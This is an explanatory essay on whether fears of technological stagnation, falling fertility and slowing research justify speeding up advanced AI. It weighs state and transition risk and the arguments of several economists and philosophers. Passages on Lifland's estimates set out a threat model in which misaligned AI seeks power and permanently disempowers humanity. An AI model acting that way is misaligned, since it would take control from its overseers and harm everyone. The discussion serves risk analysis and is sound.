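# Technological stagnation and declining dynamism as reasons to hasten advanced AI

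## State risk, transition risk and the meanings of stagnation

Technological stagnation is a lasting fall in technological and economic growth to near zero. For most of history, living standards barely changed from one generation to the next, and they have risen steadily only in about the last two centuries. Some economists, technologists and philosophers suspect that this growth could end. They point to falling birth rates, research that seems to need ever more people for each advance, and companies and governments that adapt more slowly than they used to.

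Some of these writers argue that advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most human cognitive work, including research, at or above human level, could supply the researchers that a shrinking population does not. If so, deliberately delaying it, whether for a few months or indefinitely, might keep the world from escaping stagnation. Their critics reply that stagnation comes on slowly, that societies can reverse it or treat it by other means, and that it is too small a danger to justify accepting more risk from AI. Both sides are comparing a danger that builds up over decades with one that may arrive all at once, and they need to calculate the two risks differently.

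### Risks of staying and risks of moving

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, set out the relevant distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk is a danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. A transition risk is a danger that people run once, in passing from one condition to another. (Bostrom writes "step risk"; the two names mean the same thing.)

A patient with a weak spot in an artery faces both a state risk and a transition risk. The state risk is that the artery bursts. There is some chance of this every year she leaves it untreated, so waiting ten years is about ten times as dangerous as waiting one. The transition risk is that an operation to repair the artery could kill her. She faces that danger on a single day, and postponing the operation does not multiply it and may even reduce it if surgeons improve in the meantime.

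The usual example of a state risk to humanity is an asteroid collision. *State vs. step risk*, a short reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, notes that a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 simply because the period is longer. The entry associates state risks with nature and transition risks with human activity. It infers that most of the danger lies in moving to new conditions, since human activity accounts for most of the total risk. The association is loose, though, because nuclear war is a human-made danger whose probability mounts with every year that the weapons exist.

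In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) treats the creation of superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than the best human minds, as a transition risk. He argues that the total risk stops growing afterwards, because the system either causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects) or does what its makers wanted and is powerful enough to remove the other dangers.

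Delaying advanced AI gives researchers longer to work out how to make it safe, which lowers the transition risk. It also exposes the world to existing threats for longer, and could allow other dangerous inventions to arrive first, without an AI to help contain them. A year's delay reduces total risk if it lowers the transition risk by more than it raises the other risks. Almost all disagreement on this subject is about the size of one of these two effects.

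*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the sudden, decisive AI catastrophe described in most discussions with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller AI-driven disruptions interact over time and weaken markets, democratic institutions and trust between people until the whole system collapses. To the extent that this hypothesis is right, part of the danger from AI behaves like a state risk, growing the longer a society lives with flawed systems. A single figure for the risk of building advanced AI omits that part. Delaying the most powerful systems might shorten or prolong the exposure, depending on what people do with the weaker ones in the meantime.

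Bostrom did not think the distinction favoured haste. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion post on his book, he judged the state risks of waiting without advanced AI to be small compared with the transition risk of AI. Anyone who wants to hasten AI because of stagnation therefore has to show that waiting is more dangerous than he supposed, or that the chance to make the transition will not last.

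### The hazard rate

The standard tool for adding up state risk is the hazard rate, the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Even a small hazard rate accumulates over time. If it stays at 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through one year is 99.9%, but the chance of getting through a century is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Over a thousand years the chance drops to about 37%.

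Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, notes that the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% annual probability of extinction when deciding how heavily to discount the future, and that this amounts to a 9.5% risk within a century. Nobody has measured this probability. McAleese cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that all natural risks together come to about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year, which is a thousand times smaller. Anyone who puts the state risk at 0.1% a year is therefore assuming that nearly all of it comes from things people do.

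Bostrom reports that estimates of 10 to 20% for total existential risk this century are fairly typical among those who have looked into it, though he warns that they rest heavily on subjective judgment. Spread evenly over the century, they imply a hazard rate of 0.1% to 0.22% a year. But these totals include transition risks, such as the risk from AI, so the yearly average does not measure the risk added by waiting a year.

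Hazard rates need not stay constant, and much depends on whether they fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a model that they presented to a meeting of economists, write the probability of surviving to date t as

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds),

where δ(s) is the hazard rate at time s. The integral is simply all the hazard that the world has passed through so far. If the hazard rate falls fast enough, the total stays finite however long one waits, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. Suppose that it starts at 0.1% and halves every century. The total then approaches about 0.144, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 87%. If it stays at 0.1% for ever, the total grows without limit and the chance goes to zero. People who believe in a "time of perils" hold that the world is on a path of the first kind, with a high hazard rate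 now and a very low one later if humanity gets through.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner can express both kinds of risk in the same notation, where δ is the danger per year. With pure state risk, δ depends on the level of technology, such as whether people know how to build nuclear weapons and how to deter their use. With pure transition risk, δ depends on how fast technology is advancing, because the danger comes from developing it. Their examples are a virology laboratory at the frontier of its field and the building of an AI with unknown but immediate impact. In the simplest version, δ is proportional to the speed of advance. Going twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years needed to reach a given level of technology, so the pace makes no direct difference to the total risk.

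When technology stands still, pure transition risk is zero because nobody is developing anything new, but state risk continues at the level set by existing technology. A stagnant world is therefore safer in one respect than a growing one. People who fear stagnation have to argue that state risk is the larger of the two, or that stagnation is a disaster for some other reason.

### Four things that people call stagnation

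The word covers at least four conditions, and writers slide between them.

- Slower growth. Income per person goes on rising, but at 1% a year, say, where it used to rise at 2%. The difference is large in the long run: a century of growth at 2% makes people about seven times as rich, and a century at 1% about 2.7 times. Still, they are getting richer. This is a slowdown.
- Zero growth. Technology and income per person stop rising, without any preceding disaster, and stay roughly where they are for a long time. This is stagnation in the strict sense. It leaves open whether growth will start again.
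- A permanent plateau. Growth stops and never resumes, so that the world stays for good at a level somewhere near today's. Mathematicians call a condition with no way out an absorbing state.
- Decline after a collapse. A war or a pandemic destroys much of what the world can do, and the survivors do not rebuild it.

Statistics from recent decades can show that growth has slowed, but it takes a further argument to show that growth will reach zero, and another to show that it would stay there. Decline after a collapse is a separate subject, because something else has to go badly wrong first. It enters the debate mainly as a possible consequence of the hazards that a stagnant world would face.

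Only the last two conditions appear in Bostrom's 2013 classification of existential risks, which has four classes. The first is human extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Bostrom defines maturity as having capabilities close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. In the third class, flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. In the fourth, subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them.

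Bostrom divides permanent stagnation into three cases: a collapse from which the world never recovers, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, and "plateauing", in which progress levels off perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below maturity. The third case is the permanent plateau listed above. It belongs alongside extinction because a world stuck near today's level would never settle other planets or support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, as a technologically mature civilisation could.

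Bostrom defines extinction and permanent stagnation by purely descriptive criteria, so a comfortable, peaceful world that stayed at the present level forever would count as an existential catastrophe. He adds that the concept does not require such an outcome to be bad, all things considered. Readers who care mostly about the people now alive and their grandchildren may well think that a pleasant plateau should not be classed with the death of everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a narrower definition, under which a catastrophe kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. A plateau is not itself a catastrophe under this definition, but the hazard rate stops falling there. In the version of their model where risk depends only on the level of technology, the long-run chance of survival on a plateau is zero.

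Bostrom's version is mainly concerned with whether stagnation is permanent. He thinks the important thing is that humanity ends up on a good path, and he describes a delay of even several million years as "brief" on that scale. By this standard, a stagnation of two or three centuries does almost no harm unless it raises the chance of extinction or becomes a permanent plateau. He did not regard a plateau as a pressing threat, because rapid social and technological change made it look less imminent. His example was a stable global regime that blocks further technology, perhaps with the help of ubiquitous surveillance. The newer worry is about a plateau that no one chooses or enforces.

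### How economists measure growth, and where they think it comes from

A country can produce more because more people work, because they have more machines and buildings, or because they have found better ways to use their labour and capital. Economists track the last of these with total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. They estimate its growth by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from output growth. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year while hours worked grow by 1% and the capital stock by 3%. If labour has a weight of two thirds and capital one third, roughly their shares of income in many rich countries, labour accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the growth and capital for 1 point. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity.

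Total factor productivity is the part of output that measured capital and labor don't explain. It therefore reflects new inventions, better management, workers moving to better firms, changes in regulation, and measurement errors. It is the usual measure of technology, but a fairly rough one. Slower growth in it can mean that inventors are finding less, or that businesses are making poorer use of existing inventions.

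In modern growth theory, ideas are the main source of growth. Adding machines brings diminishing returns, because a worker's second computer helps her less than the first. But any number of people can use a better method at once without wearing it out. When one engineer finds a cheaper way to make steel, every mill in the world can adopt it. A larger stock of ideas can therefore make everybody richer, and income per person can keep rising long after extra machinery has stopped paying for itself. So far, ideas have come from people looking for them. If good ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. Economists model this relationship with an "idea production function", an equation that relates the output of new ideas to the number of researchers and the existing stock of knowledge.

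Two disputed trends could slow technological progress. The first is the fall in the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have at current birth rates. Without migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its size in the long run. Below that, it eventually shrinks, and so does the pool of possible researchers. The second is a fall in research productivity, the growth in technology that the world gets per unit of research effort. If it is falling, a constant number of scientists will produce less and less growth.

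The third meaning of stagnation concerns institutions and is the hardest to pin down. Part of the worry is a decline in business dynamism, the rate at which firms start, grow, shrink and close, and at which workers move between them. The other part is institutional sclerosis, the accumulation of rules, interest groups and veto points that make a society slower to adapt. Both affect how many ideas people put to use, without necessarily reducing how many they have.

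### The argument, step by step

Put together, the case for hastening AI on account of stagnation runs as follows.

1. The trends are real: fertility, research productivity and the adaptability of institutions are falling, and will go on falling or stay low.
2. Together they lead to stagnation, and not merely to slower growth.
3. Stagnation is dangerous while it lasts, or it is permanent.
4. Advanced AI would end it.
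5. Nothing else would end it in time.
6. So delaying advanced AI costs more than it saves.

A critic can reject any of these steps while accepting the others. One can accept that birth rates are low but doubt that they will stay low for centuries, or accept a long slowdown but doubt that it ends at zero growth. Step 3 contains two claims, either of which would be enough for the argument. The first concerns state risk, the hazard the world faces for as long as it remains stagnant. The second concerns permanent stagnation, which would matter on Bostrom's view even if the hazard rate were zero. Step 4 has support from people who are not especially worried about stagnation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, holds that AI able to substitute meaningfully for human research labour would probably drive very rapid technological development. Even so, faster research might not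 overcome the rules and interest groups described in step 1. Step 5 fails if better policy, or AI tools well short of human level, would be enough to prevent stagnation.

Doubts about the individual steps also compound. Someone who gives each of the first five steps an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should put the chance that all five are true at about 33%. A one-in-three chance of a permanent plateau would still be serious, so this does not refute the argument.

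A reader can accept the first five steps and still reject the sixth, because the sixth depends on amounts. If stagnation would set in only a century from now, a five-year delay would still leave decades to build the AI that prevents it, though an indefinite ban might not. The conclusion needs estimates of how much danger and how much safety a year of waiting adds, and an explanation of why a short delay would turn into a long one.

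## The case for hastening AI to escape stagnation

People who worry about stagnation disagree about what is wrong with it. Leopold Aschenbrenner and William MacAskill fear that a stagnant world would eventually destroy itself. The economist Robin Hanson expects innovation to stop once the world's population falls. The investor Peter Thiel thinks most progress stopped fifty years ago and dislikes the politics that followed. Some philosophers and effective altruists add that a world without advanced AI would miss almost everything humanity could achieve. All these arguments lend some support to hastening AI, but several were not mainly about AI.

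### Stuck at a dangerous level of technology

In 2020 Aschenbrenner, then a student at Columbia University, argued that stagnation is dangerous in *Securing posterity*, an essay for the magazine Works in Progress. He was responding to people who think that growth is risky and standing still is safe. He accepts that technology has created the main threats to human survival, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, but argues that a world that stopped growing would still face those threats and that one of them would eventually destroy it. He compares humanity to the crew of a ship in a stormy ocean. If they stay where they are, a large enough wave will eventually capsize them, so they should head for shore as fast as they can.

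In his account, the shore is a society rich enough to protect itself. In the economic model behind the essay, people divide their resources between consumption, which creates danger, and safety, which reduces it. Air travel, for instance, spreads disease, and people can offset that risk by spending on pandemic preparedness. People in the model are impatient and care little about distant generations, but they do not want to die. As they grow richer, each extra dollar of consumption benefits them less, while their lives get better and so become more worth protecting. They therefore spend a growing share of their income on safety.

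A textbook utility function illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose that a person's wellbeing in a year is the natural logarithm of her consumption, measured in multiples of the level at which life is barely worth living. At ten times that level, a year of life is worth about 2.3 years' consumption to her, and at a hundred times, about 4.6. So after this tenfold rise in income, she will give up twice as large a share of it for the same small cut in her risk of dying.

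Aschenbrenner offers two pieces of real-world evidence. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American restrictions were mild and lasted about a month on average, although the disease was arguably deadlier than Covid-19 and killed younger people. In 2020, a much richer America suspended much of normal life. His other example is air and water pollution, which rose as Western countries industrialised and fell once they were rich enough to care about it. Both examples fit the theory but support it only weakly. Governments in 2020 also knew more about viruses, and many of their citizens could work from home. Smog harms the people who pay to remove it, whereas much of the benefit of preventing extinction goes to people who do not exist yet.

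If the theory is right, the yearly risk of catastrophe first rises and then falls as the economy grows. Faster growth makes the world more dangerous at first, and Aschenbrenner says that critics of growth might seem to be right for a few hundred years. But humanity reaches the period of falling risk sooner, so the total risk is smaller. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar conclusion in their later model, where the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero.

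This assumes that safety spending works moderately well. If it works very well, growth lowers risk from the start. If it hardly works, a catastrophe is certain whatever anyone does, and Aschenbrenner proposes to ignore this case because no choice could secure a long future. That is reasonable for someone who cares only about the very long run, but someone who also cares about the next few generations might prefer slower growth because it would postpone the catastrophe.

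The argument applies even if stagnation is temporary. Only the stronger claim, that catastrophe becomes inevitable, requires a permanent plateau. If the risk of catastrophe were 0.1% a year, two centuries of stagnation would carry about an 18% chance of catastrophe. At 0.01% a year, the chance would be about 2%. Stagnation itself would add less risk than these figures, since a growing world would also have faced some risk over the same period.

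Aschenbrenner acknowledges two weaknesses in the model. It assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, although every country benefits from preventing a global catastrophe and is tempted to let others pay. It also treats danger as coming from the use of technology, when some may come from inventing it, which is the transition risk described earlier. The second weakness matters most for AI. His essay mentions that AI might "go rogue", and he hopes that our richer descendants will be able to keep it in check. An EA Forum post, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, objects that hurrying over the peak may be a mistake if the peak is high enough, as it could be with human-level AI. The post also raises the possibility of flattening the curve by spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth.

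### MacAskill's climber

MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford and one of the founders of effective altruism, makes a similar argument in chapter 7 of his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares humanity to someone climbing a sheer cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if she stops, so her best chance is to keep climbing to the top. A world that had stopped at 1920s technology, for example, would have had to keep burning fossil fuels because it had no good substitute. His main concern, more than lost income, is that a long halt at an unsustainable level of technology would raise the chance of extinction or of a collapse without recovery, and so deprive all later generations of their lives or their prospects.

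But he wrote that he did not know whether speeding up AI would be good, since slower progress would leave more time to prepare and faster progress would make stagnation less likely. Some of his allies thought he still gave stagnation too much weight. Eli Lifland argued in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the book overestimated the risk from stagnation and underestimated the risk that misaligned AI would take over.

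By 2025 MacAskill was mainly worried about change coming too fast. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation for people who want to do good, he said he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by a decade with at least a century's worth of technological development. To illustrate this, he imagined the years from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten. In that decade, the bombing of Hiroshima would come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought the American government would probably have acted more aggressively with 24 hours to decide instead of 13 days.

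MacAskill expects AI-driven progress to be too fast for human institutions and recommends slowing it. He suggests that economic growth of about 10% a year, close to China's at its fastest, would be a good rate. This fits his argument about the climber, who can move too fast as well as too slowly. At 10% growth the economy doubles in a little over seven years, so the pace he recommends is still far from stagnation.

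### A deadline set by falling population

Hanson gives a more direct reason to hurry in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks the world produces innovations roughly in proportion to the size of its economy. He expects this relationship to last because companies and governments have long tried to get more innovation by other means, without much success. World population will plausibly peak in about thirty years and then decline, and he expects the economy to shrink with it and innovation to "grind to a halt". He calculates that the world will get less than a century's worth of further innovation before that happens. He does not expect innovation to restart until well after birth rates recover, which could take many centuries.

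Human-level AI could prevent this by replacing the missing people. If it becomes cheap enough before the decline has gone far, the economy can keep growing while the population shrinks. Hanson thinks this deadline will be hard to meet, and that deliberately slowing AI will make it harder. He applies the same deadline to other hoped-for inventions, such as artificial wombs and ways to extend life or fertility. Inventors would have to develop them and bring down their costs while the economy was still large enough to support the effort.

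The argument is strongest if AI is difficult to build. If human-level AI would take another sixty years of full effort, a ten-year delay could push it into the period when the world is losing the people and money needed to build it. If it is five years away, as MacAskill thinks possible, it would still arrive long before the population had fallen far, even with a ten-year delay. People who expect advanced AI soon therefore have the least reason to fear that a short delay would make it miss Hanson's deadline.

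Hanson predicts a pause of centuries but says little about why that would be bad. One reader of his blog argued that it might not be, because if innovation falls in proportion to population, just as many people will live at each stage of technological progress, and the stages will simply take longer. The reader compared this to slowing down the whole universe, which would harm nobody. The comparison fails if the world faces dangers that do not slow down with it. Halving the population would not halve the rate of asteroid impacts, and two hostile governments with nuclear weapons can start a war whatever the size of their populations. Combined with Aschenbrenner's account of state risk, Hanson's pause is a reason for alarm.

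### Thiel and the one field that still moves

Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir. According to The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel*, he has argued publicly since 2011 that technological growth slowed from the 1970s onwards, except in computers, the internet, mobile phones and perhaps now AI. In The Spectator's interview *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he says people were slow to notice because one-time economic gains hid the slower progress. He credits those gains to tax cuts and deregulation under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, and to globalisation under Bill Clinton and Tony Blair in the 1990s. He thinks governments now need to do something very different.

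In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, Thiel dated the end of progress to the summer of 1969, when Woodstock followed the moon landing by three weeks and "the hippies won". Heer (2025), in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, finds this explanation ridiculous. He points out that Richard Nixon, Reagan and Thatcher won the elections, and had the low-tax, deregulating programme that Thiel still favours. But Heer does not dismiss the slowdown itself. He notes that the Marxist historians Eric Hobsbawm and Robert Brenner also described a long downturn beginning in the early 1970s, so one can believe in it without sharing any of Thiel's politics.

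Thiel himself attributes the stagnation to fear. Nuclear weapons made people wonder where science was heading, and some decades later they began to regulate it and slow it down. He says the result is a "really lame world where nothing happens", though one that may be harder to blow up, and he wants to end the stagnation anyway. Aschenbrenner would not agree that stagnation has made the world safer.

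One of his reasons is economic. He defines technology as doing more with less. A country that cannot do this has to choose between spending more, which leads to runaway deficits, and spending less, which leads to cruel rationing. Young people cannot afford houses, and the old, who outnumber them, hold on to power. So a society should take growth where it can get it, and if AI is the only source left, he says, "we would be out of our minds not to take it." The argument is the same whether a country is in this position for thirty years or forever.

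Thiel is not very enthusiastic about AI itself. The evangelical organisation CBMW (2025) quotes him telling Douthat that AI is "more than a nothing burger" but "less than the total transformation of our society." He told The Spectator that a few large companies may capture most of the gains, and that AI will probably replace workers more than it helps them. He doubts that it will bring in enough to fix the American budget deficit. It could also raise prices, because data centres need a lot of electricity and regulation makes it hard to build more supply.

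If he is right, AI might be worth having but not enough to end stagnation, and a year's delay would therefore do little harm. But weaker AI would also be less likely to kill everyone, so delay would have less benefit too. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, points out that the largest hopes and the worst fears both assume AI will be extraordinarily capable. Almost every account of how AI could cause human extinction depends on this assumption, and AI that capable could do as much good as harm. A writer who assumes AI will be transformative when counting the benefits, but only modestly useful when counting the risks, is therefore biasing the comparison.

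### The world state that promises safety

Thiel's other reason is his fear that people might turn to world government to protect themselves from existential risks. He told Douthat that "one-world governance" is the default political answer to such risks, a remark that his friend Joe Lonsdale quotes in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. According to *EA as Antichrist*, an EA Forum post that summarizes Thiel's views without endorsing or attacking them, he believes that the Antichrist will promise peace and safety but create a stagnant global state, and that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay in the religious journal *First Things* in which Thiel and Sam Wolfe imagine the Antichrist as a well-meaning administrator. They cast AI safety researchers as his unwitting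 helpers because the researchers call for worldwide treaties, common regulations and coordinated moratoriums on AI.

Lichtenberg objects that the description fits anyone who wants to regulate Thiel's businesses, and that nobody can sensibly discuss a particular rule if one side thinks the other is working for the Antichrist. Thiel's financial interests are a good reason to check what he says, but they do not make it false, and the fear does not depend on the theology. Bostrom's example of how a plateau might become permanent was a stable global regime that blocks new technology. An authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere might also be able to stop other inventions, and no competitor would be left outside its control to start again.

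This is a strong argument against a ban that a single world authority enforces indefinitely. It is much weaker against a company that postpones a model by six months, or against two governments that agree to limit the size of their systems and can both withdraw. The fear also conflicts somewhat with Thiel's account of the 1970s. If the atomic bomb frightened people into restraining science, a frightening AI could do the same, and the faster it arrived, the less time they would have to find a milder response. Hastening AI might then bring about the kind of government he wants to avoid.

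### A future that never comes

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the very long-run future, can make a different argument for AI. They hold that future people matter, that there could be enormously many of them, and that people today can affect how their lives go. A comfortable world that never advances is a disaster on this view, as it is on Bostrom's.

Suppose humanity decides AI is too dangerous and never builds it. People live on Earth about as well as they do now for another 100,000 years, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills them. They might have achieved a ten-millionth of one percent of what was possible. If a good future with AI would achieve 50%, stagnation loses 49.9999999 percentage points, while extinction this century would lose 50. For anyone who measures outcomes this way, permanent stagnation is about as bad as extinction. The numbers are invented, but the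 conclusion does not depend on their exact values.

Whether to pause then depends on the relative probabilities. A pause would be well worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by five percentage points and raised the chance of permanent stagnation by one, but a terrible mistake if those figures were reversed. The argument doesn't include an estimate of either figure. Like Bostrom's view, it also depends entirely on the stagnation being permanent, whereas Aschenbrenner or Thiel would already consider three hundred years of stagnation serious.

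The weakest part of the argument is the claim that humanity needs AI to reach its potential. Supporters say that deflecting asteroids, mastering biology and settling other star systems are probably too complicated for people to manage unaided, and that AI could greatly speed up research that would otherwise take millennia. But a civilisation with 100,000 years ahead of it has time for research that takes millennia. For humanity never to reach its potential without AI, there would have to be some further obstacle, such as a population that never recovers or a world state that never falls. A voluntary refusal to build AI would have to last for about 4,000 generations, any of which could reverse it.

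People can find the argument convincing without calling for haste. They can accept that misaligned AI might cause extinction, support work on safeguards, and ask only that those who propose a pause count the risk of stagnation among its disadvantages.

### From growth in general to AI in particular

Aschenbrenner's argument supports anything that makes people richer. He calculates that doubling people's consumption might raise their concern about catastrophe roughly as much as lowering their discount rate from 2% to 1.4%. He also suggests that relieving poverty could be the most effective way to reduce existential risk. A reader who fully agreed with his essay could reasonably campaign for cheaper housing, more vaccine research or foreign aid without having any opinion about AI.

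This becomes a case for AI only if the other sources of growth are failing, and Hanson and Thiel both offer reasons to think they are. The arguments are stronger together than any one is alone. The combined case is that population falls, innovation fades, the world spends centuries with the weapons it already has, and AI is the most likely way out. It depends on stagnation being long but not permanent, and it leaves open how soon AI must arrive.

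Growth from AI might also fail to bring the safety that Aschenbrenner expects from growth in general. In his account, people value their lives more as they become richer, so over centuries they spend more on protection, which reduces the risk. If AI produced a century of progress in a decade, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* envisages, new dangers could arrive well before voters and governments had adjusted their priorities and increased that spending.

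One can also favour haste without worrying about stagnation. Barnett wants to accelerate AI because he expects it to bring better medicine and much greater prosperity to people alive today, and he thinks nobody can predict what a policy will do over billions of years. He estimates that during a ten-year delay, nearly a billion people would die whom faster medical progress might have saved. That loss of life would be the same in a world with healthy birth rates and steady 2% growth. He would still accept a one-year delay that lowered the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one.

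## The case that stagnation is no reason to hurry

Lifland, a forecaster, cares about future generations as much as MacAskill does, but he estimates the dangers from stagnation and AI very differently. He thinks stagnation this century is about seven times less likely than MacAskill does and expects it to last about two thirds as long, so he puts the resulting extinction risk roughly ten times lower. He also gives a 35% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, will take over this century, while MacAskill gave 3%. Together, these differences make the danger from AI, relative to the danger from stagnation, about a hundred times greater in Lifland's estimates than in MacAskill's.

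Lifland gets his 35% by multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened, using a framework from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The first three steps are that by 2100 people will be able to build AI that makes its own plans and outdoes humans at gaining power (80%), that they will have strong incentives to build it (85%), and that making it safe will be much harder than making it look good enough to use (75%). The last three are that some of these systems will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage (90%), that they will permanently disempower humanity (80%), and that this will be an existential catastrophe (95%). Carlsmith first arrived at 5% by 2070, and later at more than 10%. Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, put the risk above 77%. The method shows where people disagree, but the inputs are still personal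 judgments.

### Why stagnation might not last

Lifland expects no stagnation, mainly because he thinks AI will probably transform the economy before 2100, so growth will not have time to stop. He expects that if growth did falter, some country would try human cloning or genetic enhancement despite the current taboos, because the first to succeed could become a world power.

He also thinks a stagnant world could escape fairly easily, since only one country has to restart growth. For stagnation to last thousands of years, every society would have to remain unable or unwilling to grow. Lifland doubts that a single world culture or government could last that long without very advanced technology to enforce it. He finds it more plausible that repeated catastrophes would interrupt the recovery. In that case, the best remedy would be to prevent the catastrophes or build refuges that help people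 recover from them.

He concludes that general technological progress is roughly neutral for the long-run future and that faster AI is bad. But his optimism about stagnation depends partly on AI arriving. His figures imply a one-in-four chance of stagnation in a century without transformative AI. His argument is therefore strong against hurrying AI by a few years, but much weaker as a case for never building it.

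A similar argument applies to worries about population decline. Population growth has contributed only a modest part of recent economic growth in rich countries. Education and a rising share of workers in research have contributed more, and since only about 1% of Americans work in research, that share could keep rising for decades. Groups that have many children and keep them in the community would also make up a growing part of the population, which could eventually raise birth rates again.

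A society stuck with a dangerous technology could also give it up, as countries have so far refused to clone people. This is harder when the whole economy runs on the technology, as it did on fossil fuels in MacAskill's example of the 1920s. But anyone who wants to prevent extinction can fund pandemic preparedness or AI safety research now, which is more direct than raising birth rates or incomes and waiting for richer people to demand more safety.

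Some who take this view add that digital minds will probably replace human reproduction as the main source of new people within about a thousand years, which would make today's birth rates irrelevant in the very long run. This argument, like Lifland's optimism, depends on technology that a permanent ban on AI might prevent.

### Ten million years of patience

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a seemingly overwhelming argument for speed. Bostrom estimates that the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, could support 10²³ biological humans. Each second of delay in settling them therefore means losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

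But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concludes that people who want to maximise total wellbeing should put safety far ahead of speed. For them, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

The calculation is simple. Suppose humanity has a probability p of achieving a good future lasting T years, with every year equally valuable. Going ahead now is worth pT. Waiting D years to raise the probability by Δ is worth (p + Δ)(T − D), which is better if

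D < ΔT / (p + Δ).

If T is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, the longest worthwhile delay is at least ten million years, because p + Δ cannot be more than 1.

This leaves out the danger that humanity will die while it waits. With a constant hazard rate h, the probability of surviving the delay is e^(−hD). Suppose that successful AI would remove this hazard, and ignore the few years lost from such a long future. Waiting is then better only if

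D < ln(1 + Δ/p) / h.

If p is 50% and the hazard rate is one in a million per year, Ord's estimate for natural risks, the same one-point gain in safety justifies waiting about 20,000 years. At a hazard rate of 0.1% per year, it justifies waiting only about 20 years. Bostrom's rule of minimising existential risk still holds, since it includes the risks of waiting, but the ten-million-year figure applies only if waiting is almost perfectly safe.

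The strength of this argument therefore depends on how dangerous a stagnant world would be. Thorstad (2023) criticizes longtermist calculations more generally, arguing in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that they exaggerate the value of reducing one risk because they ignore the background risk from all the others. If humanity survives AI but remains in danger from other risks, it may not last for the billion years in the formula.

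Barnett objects to using this kind of reasoning at all. He points out that outside debates about AI, hardly anyone asks people to justify a decision by its effects over billions of years. That is true, though few other decisions carry a serious risk of killing everyone.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom noticed in 2003 that his conclusion changes if we care mainly about people who already exist. They will die of old age if technology develops too slowly, so we have to weigh that against the risk of a catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he applies this standard to AI and finds that launching it fairly soon is often best, even at a high risk of disaster. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

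The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was dismayed by Bostrom's paper, as he explains in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He doesn't dispute that superintelligent AI could extend lives enormously if it went well. His first complaint is that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Bostrom says this openly and leaves future generations for later work, but the forum version of the paper warns that this work "might never get done". Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to postpone, and says the thought of the paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares.

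He also argues that Bostrom's calculation measures the wrong thing even for people alive today, because it counts only their own life expectancy and wellbeing, and many of them also care about what happens after they die. Häggström suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but it seems likely that many parents would refuse to bet their children's lives even at much better odds than Bostrom considers.

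His third objection is that AI companies have not asked for humanity's consent, as a surgeon would ask for a patient's before operating. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring support from a solid majority of the world's population. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, ended a recent essay on AI's dangers with the words "We have no time to lose," and Häggström fears that ambition could lead someone like Amodei to launch superintelligence without asking anybody.

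Consent is a good reason to let the public decide, but it is not a reason for them to choose either speed or delay. A long delay also affects people who have not agreed to it, including patients whom AI-developed medicine might have saved. Häggström's objections are strongest against people who want to hurry for the sake of those now alive. They don't refute Aschenbrenner's argument for growth, which already gives great weight to future generations.

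### A ban with no end date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, such an AI would not help a stagnant world. They want governments to stop its development and have published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the book's website.

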